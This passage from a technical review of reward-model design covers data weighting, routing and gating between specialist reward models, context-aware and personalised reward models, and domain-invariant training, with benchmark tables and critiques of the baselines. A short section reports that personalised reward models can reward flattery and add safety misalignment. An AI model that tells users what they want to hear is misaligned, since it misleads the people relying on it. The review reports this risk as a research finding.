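The main obstacle is compute, because the method has to train a model several times. On two of the smaller training sets, weighting took 49 and 58 GPU-hours before it became the best option for the compute used. Driss and colleagues therefore learned the weights on the half-billion-parameter model and reused them, without further search, on models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The weights lowered the test loss at every size.

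They also trained a small rule with 4,609 parameters that predicts a weight from the text of a prompt and its two answers. A rule trained on 45,000 human pairs and 5,000 STEM pairs still helped when they applied it to the full Arena dataset, most of which was not in its training data. Such a rule could help a developer who keeps collecting feedback.

Weighting the data can still lead to overfitting. On the full Arena dataset with Expert as the target, the first few weight adjustments lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the loss on the target set. This is unsurprising, since 3,000 examples had to determine more than 155,000 weights.

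### Regression theorems

Driss and colleagues prove that choosing examples from the source data can beat the usual method of training on all of it and then fine-tuning on the target set. Their proofs concern linear regression with fewer target examples than parameters, so the target set is too small to learn the task from alone. An idealised selector trains a model on every subset of the source data of a given size and keeps the subset whose model has the lowest error on the target set.

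In the first theorem, about half the source labels are correct and the rest are off by an amount δ, in a direction that depends on an irrelevant feature. More source data doesn't remove this bias. As the source dataset grows, the selector's error falls to zero, but the fine-tuned model's expected squared error stays at or above

δ² / (2π(1 + n)²)

where n is the number of target examples. (This is the version for one particular setting of the model.) With 4 target examples, the minimum is about 0.0064δ². With 100 it is about 0.000016δ², so the guaranteed advantage almost disappears once target data is plentiful. A single weight on the source dataset couldn't remove the bias, because it would scale the correct and incorrect labels together.

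In the second theorem, the wrong labels are extremely wrong. If the selector keeps 40% of 1,000 source examples, the probability that it keeps only correct ones is at least 1 − e^−20, which is practically 1. The third theorem shows that selection can help even when every label is correct, if the source inputs vary in different directions from the target inputs. In the theorem's example, the selector does no better than training on everything when the inputs vary in the same way.

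These results explain why weighting can work, but they don't guarantee that the practical method will find good weights. There are about 10^28 ways to choose 40 examples out of 100, so no one could run the selector on real data. The first two theorems also require the source data to contain enough correct labels. If every source annotator disagrees with the target set about something, no choice of examples can correct the disagreement.

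### The case for simple mixtures

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) argue in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that elaborate methods for balancing tasks are mostly unnecessary. They tested several in image recognition and reinforcement learning, including gradient surgery and the procedure that MORE uses to find the shortest combination of gradients. None consistently beat simply adding up the tasks' losses, once the plain sum was given standard regularisation and stabilisation. Some earlier papers had reported results on the same validation data they used for tuning, which can make a new method look better than it is.

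Kurin and colleagues suggest that many elaborate methods work by reducing overfitting. They also cite work by Xin and co-authors, who found that carefully tuned fixed weights can match the elaborate methods. MORE's results fit the overfitting explanation fairly well, since it lowered calibration error but barely changed accuracy.

This objection also applies to worst-group training, although that method has a different goal. When the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights leads to the same solution. In the 60–40 example, this means counting each minority label 1.5 times. The adaptive method is then mainly a convenient way to find the weights. Trial and error is feasible for two groups, but with five groups, testing five values for each of the four independent weight ratios would take 625 training runs.

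Newer tests on language models are mixed. Gradient surgery by module often beat plain mixing, but in Lin and colleagues' smaller model, a simple penalty for drifting did almost as well as their more elaborate method. *Multi-Task GRPO* clearly improved results on the worst-performing task, but compared its method with uniform sampling and an automatic curriculum, not with tuned fixed weights. The case for simple mixtures is weakest when the alternative is to weight each example separately, because nobody can tune 155,000 weights by hand. Even there, one tuned weight per source would be a useful baseline, especially for synthetic labels.

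### Choosing the target set

The person who picks the target set decides which preferences count as correct. Arena, where several of the researchers work, built Expert by filtering its data for sophisticated prompts, which make up about 5.5% of the total. The STEM labels come partly from annotators with relevant degrees or work experience and partly from checks of mathematical correctness. Weighting tends to reduce the influence of ordinary users whose preferences conflict with those labels, just as it does for bots. The calculation does not distinguish a careless vote from a considered one that reflects different values.

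The goal used to choose the weights can matter as much as the examples. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues wanted the reward model's average scores to rank chatbots in the same order as human votes did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.541 without weighting, 0.565 with weights chosen to predict individual preferences, and 0.625 with weights chosen to improve the ranking.

Methods without a target set depend on similar choices by the developer. Worst-group training protects a minority only if the developer lists it as a group, so dividing people by country does not protect a religious minority within a country. MORE is designed to capture what its datasets have in common, which depends on the datasets the developer includes.

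A developer could also use a target set to protect a minority. In the college-admissions example, the target set could be labels from low-income students, and weighting would then favour examples that help the chatbot serve those students. But the developer would need separate tests for everyone else. Driss and colleagues' STEM test pairs come from the same sources as the target set, so a low loss on those pairs can't show whether the reward model got worse for other Arena users.

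## Trials of routing and separate reward models

When two datasets give opposite labels to the same kind of answer, no choice of weights can make one score suit both. A developer can instead keep several scores, as Meta did with Llama 2's separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but then has to decide which score applies to each prompt. A gate blends the scores, while a router picks one reward model. The developer can also keep a single reward model and add the context, or some information about the user, to its input.

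### How accurate a router has to be

Suppose specialist reward models are right about 75% of preference pairs in their own domain and 55% outside it, while a pooled model is right about 70% everywhere. If a router sends a share q of the pairs to the right specialist, overall accuracy is

0.75q + 0.55(1 − q) = 0.55 + 0.20q

This is above 0.70 only if q is above 0.75. A router that is right 90% of the time gives an accuracy of 73%, and a coin toss between two specialists gives 65%. In general, the router has to be right more often than

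(pooled accuracy − accuracy outside the domain) / (accuracy in the domain − accuracy outside the domain)

A small improvement in the pooled model raises this threshold a lot. If the pooled model were right 73% of the time, the router would have to be right more than 90% of the time. Each specialist also has less data. Five specialists that split 100,000 pairs equally get 20,000 each, so the 75% in the example must already include any loss in accuracy from the smaller datasets.

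Routing can raise overall accuracy while lowering it in a small domain. Suppose 90% of pairs come from one large domain and the rest from a small one, and the router correctly identifies 95% of the pairs from the large domain but only half of those from the small one. The router is then right for 90.5% of all pairs, and overall accuracy is 73.1%, which is better than pooling. But accuracy in the small domain is 65%, five points worse than pooling.

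### Specialists and a pooled model trained on the same data

Su, Pan and colleagues came closest to a fair test of separate reward models in *RM-OPD* (2026). They used generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. They trained three specialists, one each on preference pairs in mathematics, code and safety, and a pooled model on all 74,000 pairs. All four started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also used on-policy distillation to train a single student on the specialists' word probabilities.

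The table gives average accuracy over the domains in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Specialist for each domain | Pooled model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 72.58% | 70.11% | 71.64% |
| RewardBench | 91.98% | 89.13% | 91.47% |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.76% | 61.61% | 69.05% |
| JudgeBench | 69.71% | 57.82% | 69.29% |

The specialists beat the pooled model on every benchmark, by 2.5 to 12 points. Each judgement used a model of the same size, although the developer would have to store three. But the scores in the first column are for perfect routing, because each specialist judged only pairs from its own domain.

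For a second starting model, a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs fell as each domain was added. It was 96.42% after training on mathematics alone, 93.96% with code data added, and 92.62% with safety data as well. Across four mathematics tests, however, adding code data lowered accuracy only slightly, and adding safety data then lowered it by 2.96 points.

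These results also give a minimum routing accuracy for real models. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the safety specialist was right 83.92% of the time, the pooled model 82.16% and the mathematics specialist 68.92%. If every misrouted safety pair went to the mathematics specialist, the router would have to send 88% of safety pairs to the safety specialist to match the pooled model.

Distillation avoids this risk because routing happens only during training, when the developer knows each pair's domain. The distilled model recovered most of what the pooled model lost, but it also got feedback on every word of its critiques, while the pooled model learned only from whether its final verdict was correct. The specialists also had written criteria for each domain while they taught the distilled model. With the second starting model, those criteria added 1.70 points to average accuracy and made the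 critiques about a quarter longer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the domains apart.

Specialist models can also leave some domains uncovered. None of the three specialists covered chat, where the distilled model scored 60.98% on one test and the pooled model scored 58.14%. On one creative-writing test, the pooled model scored 67.72% and the distilled model 64.96%.

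### Gates that combine several scores

With K scores, a gated reward model calculates

final score = g₁(x) × r₁(x, y) + … + g_K(x) × r_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r₁ to r_K are the separate scores, and g₁ to g_K are weights that depend on the prompt. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks how to make a poison. A refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, and a full answer scores 0.9 and 0.1. If the gate puts a weight of 0.8 on safety, the refusal gets 0.76 and the full answer 0.26. The refusal scores higher whenever the weight on safety is above about 0.47. A gate can therefore be somewhat wrong about a prompt and still rank the answers correctly, whereas a router that picks the helpfulness model ranks this pair incorrectly.

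An early example of this design is ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). They froze an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and added 19 outputs that predict ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They then trained a small gating network on preference pairs to set the weight of each rating. Most of the ratings rose with an answer's length, so a weighted sum would have favoured long answers. To prevent this, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating, chosen so that the adjusted rating had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

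ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. The gain was largest on difficult chat prompts (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), while the score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The two models are almost the same size, but ArmoRM was also trained on detailed ratings from eight datasets. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a pooled model trained on the same data or for the same 19 outputs combined with fixed weights, so the gain may come from the ratings rather than the gate.

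A gate that uses only the prompt also can't help when two people send the same prompt but want different answers. *PrefMoE* (2026), which learns rewards for sequences of states and actions from annotators who disagree, bases its gate on the whole sequence. The sequence gives the gate more information than a prompt would, but it doesn't identify the annotator.

### Routers that pick one reward model

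*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) introduces BayesianRouter, which chooses one of four small, publicly available reward models to judge each pair of responses. This takes much less compute than running all four and taking a vote.

The router first learns from 50,402 labelled pairs which reward model tends to be right about which kind of pair, and it keeps learning while a policy trains. For each new pair, it draws a random but plausible estimate of each reward model's usefulness and picks the model with the highest estimate, so it still sometimes picks a model with an uncertain record.

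The table shows how often the model the router chose labelled a pair correctly, before any learning during policy training. The tests leave out pairs that all four models got wrong, so a perfect router would score 100%.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 79.80% | 84.48% |
| Best single model | 81.43% | 87.65% |
| Majority vote of all four | 83.17% | 85.64% |
| Router | 90.31% | 87.92% |

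The router's lead of almost 9 points over the best single model shrank to 0.3 points on RewardBench 2. It had trained partly on HelpSteer3, so it had probably learned patterns specific to that dataset. It also made serious mistakes in some categories. On pairs that test precise instruction following, it scored 65.60%, while one of the four reward models alone scored 70.92%.

Wu and Lu didn't train a pooled reward model on the 50,402 pairs, and such a model might have adapted to HelpSteer3 just as well. Their results show that routing can beat the individual reward models it chooses from, but not that it beats pooling the data.

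Policies trained with the full system did slightly better than those trained with any single reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 75.66%, compared with 74.53% for the best single reward model. In the same tests, LASER, an earlier router that picks one reward model for a whole batch of prompts, did worse than the best single reward model on all five benchmarks.

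No human labels are available during policy training, so the router learns by treating a choice of reward model as good if the policy's DPO loss is low. The loss is low when the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the policy already favours, so the router may learn to pick reward models that agree with the policy over accurate ones. In a simulation with known labels, this stage raised labelling accuracy only from 87.92% to 88.23%.

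Another way to specialise, which takes fewer resources, is to give a language-model judge written instructions for each domain, which *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) calls evaluation skills. Instructions from the wrong domain could make the judge significantly worse, which is another form of misrouting. A single set of instructions for several domains helped stronger models but not two smaller ones, which it sometimes made slightly worse. The paper suggests that smaller models struggle to follow complicated conditions, so pooling the instructions may also require a capable model.

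### Reward models that receive the context

Many prompts don't contain enough information to determine which answer is better. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza industry. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second is better for a student in a business competition.

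The researchers separate a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers in the user's actual context. The reward model's estimate of the difference is D in the true context and D′ in the context it assumes. Then

|Δ − D′| ≤ |Δ − D| + |D − D′|

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the context is known, and the second is the error added by assuming the wrong context. If Δ is 2, D is 1.5 and D′ is −1, the two terms are 0.5 and 2.5. Most of the error comes from assuming the wrong context, so better labels for the same ambiguous prompts would do little to reduce it.

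To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate the RPR (reasonable preference reversal) dataset, which has more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. The two examples in a pair share a prompt and answers but have contexts that reverse the preference, so a model without the context can only guess. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 51.0% without the context and 86.7% when given a one-sentence criterion as context. After fine-tuning on about 34,000 examples, many of them from RPR, it scored 98.5%.

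Fine-tuning did little harm when there was no context. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 77.2% on votes from Chatbot Arena and rose from 81.8% to 83.8% on RewardBench. The fine-tuned model is the same size as the original but had more training data. Pitis and colleagues' main results don't include a model fine-tuned on the same examples with the context removed.

The benefit is much smaller when the context is a guess. When GPT-4 read each Arena prompt and its two answers and proposed a context, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which answer the user chose, but a deployed system wouldn't have that information.

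Reward models can also ignore the context they receive. The researchers added an instruction to give bad answers high ratings, so a model that followed it should have disagreed with most of the original labels. The fine-tuned model still agreed with 51.8% of them on Arena data, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39.3%.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) combined written context with a gate in *MiCRo*. They froze a 3-billion-parameter reward model and trained several small outputs, called heads, on ordinary preference pairs. The pairs weren't labeled with the quality each judgment was based on, so the heads had to learn the different preferences without that information. The gate blends the heads' predicted probabilities instead of their scores, which can be on different scales. In a second stage, they trained the gate on 50 examples per quality in which the prompt also stated what the user wanted.

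The table compares MiCRo with a single head on the same frozen model.

| Preference pairs used in training | Test | Single head | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 81.1% |

Most of the 16-point gain in the second row reflects a weak pooled baseline, so it isn't strong evidence against pooling. The single head was right about only 33% of pairs judged on scientific rigour, while MiCRo was right about 81%. But the RPR training set had only 5,800 pairs, and the researchers had removed those on which every quality favoured the same answer. With preference-700K, a much larger general dataset, the single head did far better and MiCRo's lead fell to about one point.

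The models are nearly equal in size and used the same preference pairs, but only MiCRo's gate also had examples with the context. MiCRo also did worse on some qualities, such as storytelling, where its accuracy in the second row was 75.3%, compared with 83.8% for the single head.

Nobody chooses what each head learns, so a head may represent a harmful preference. Shen and colleagues recommend testing every head on safety data and disabling any that gives unusually high scores to rejected answers.

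### Reward models that adapt to the user

Users seldom write down their preferences. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to infer them from earlier choices. An encoder reads a few pairs of answers that a user has compared and produces a range of plausible vectors that summarise the user's taste. The reward model takes one of these vectors as an extra input when it scores an answer. Training rewards accurate predictions of the user's other choices and penalises vectors that depart from a standard distribution, which discourages the encoder from storing more about the user than it needs.

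The reward model's scores may be much larger for some users than for others, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to other answers in the data. This is close to a Borda score for one person, so it doesn't mix the preferences of people who disagree.

One set of trials compared a pooled reward model with a personalised one, using simulated users who judged answers by different ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset. With two users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, the pooled model was right 49.8% of the time and the personalised model 74.8%. With four users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. Both reward models used the same small language model and the same training pairs, but the personalised one also had an encoder and a few of each user's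 earlier choices.

Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all the users agreed, which made pooling look as bad as possible. When two users disagree about every remaining pair, a model that doesn't know which user is asking can do little better than guess. The researchers say they used simulated users because no large, realistic dataset of diverse preferences existed. They didn't compare their model with a separate reward model for each type of user.

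The personalised model matched the pooled one when the extra information was useless, either because the researchers had reversed half of a user's earlier labels at random or because everyone in the data had the same preferences. With a quarter of the labels reversed, it still did better than the pooled model.

These tests cover new users whose tastes resemble those in the training data, but not groups with preferences that the model has never seen. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that demographic variety alone isn't enough for a model to learn such preferences. The training users have to differ in ways that change which answer is best.

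Asking users for more choices can make a reward model more accurate, but it takes up their time. When Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer written profiles of five simulated users, their reward model's accuracy rose from 52.8% without a profile to 63.7% with a profile based on two choices and 76.2% with one based on 32. With the true profiles, accuracy was 80.3%. Poddar and colleagues' method can also select the most informative questions, which halved the number needed in a simulated robot task.

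Personalisation also creates a privacy risk. The method needs no demographic data, but its vectors for users with the same preferences were close together. A stored vector could therefore reveal something about a user's values that the user never stated. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) instead puts a written persona in the reward model's prompt. A user could read and correct a persona, although it might reveal just as much.

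Another danger is that a personalised model will tell users what they want to hear. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets. They found that performance could differ by up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagreed, and that personalisation could introduce up to 20% safety misalignment. Accuracy tests can't detect flattery, because a reward model scores well on them when it correctly predicts that someone prefers flattery. A developer could limit the danger by personalising only features such as tone and length, and using a shared reward model for truth and safety.

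### Training features that domains share

Instead of separating domains, Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to make a reward model ignore the differences between them. Their method, DIAL, uses labelled preference pairs from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain. It adds two outputs to a language model:

1. The reward head learns to predict preferences from the labelled source pairs.
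2. The critic head learns to estimate how far apart the model's internal representations of source and target text are. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other.
3. Training then changes the language model to reduce that distance while the reward head continues to learn.

If this works, a good answer in Korean has nearly the same representation as a good answer in English, and the reward head can score both.

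Wu and Choudhury prove that error in the target domain is at most the error in the source domain plus KW/2, where W is the distance between the domains and K limits how fast the score can change. But the proof assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains, which rules out conflicting preferences.

The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and included a pooled model and a single-task baseline. The table gives averages over the tests in each setting. The essay row shows correlation with human scores, and the other rows show accuracy.

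| Source to target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels only | Pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.620 | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Formal to noisy Reddit posts | 0.670 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Essay fragments to whole essays | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 0.860 |

DIAL beat training on source labels alone in every comparison. It did as well as training on target labels on translated posts but much worse on whole essays, so unlabelled text was a poor substitute for labels when the tasks differed a lot.

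The last two columns show the effect of pooling directly. Adding source labels to the target labels improved the average in every row, although by only 0.003 for essays. Across the twelve separate tests on Reddit posts, pooling lowered accuracy only once, by one percentage point. The pooled model was the same size but had more labelled data. These domains differ mainly in language or style, so an answer that is better in one should usually be better in the other.

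DIAL could do harm where that isn't true. Wu and Choudhury describe a toy case in which the model has to pick the odd one out, which is a vegetable among fruit in the source task and a fruit among vegetables in the target task. The model could correctly match fruit in one task with vegetables in the other. It could also match fruit with fruit, in which case it would learn to avoid fruit and get every target choice wrong. Either match would bring the two sets of representations together, and training has no target labels to show which is correct.
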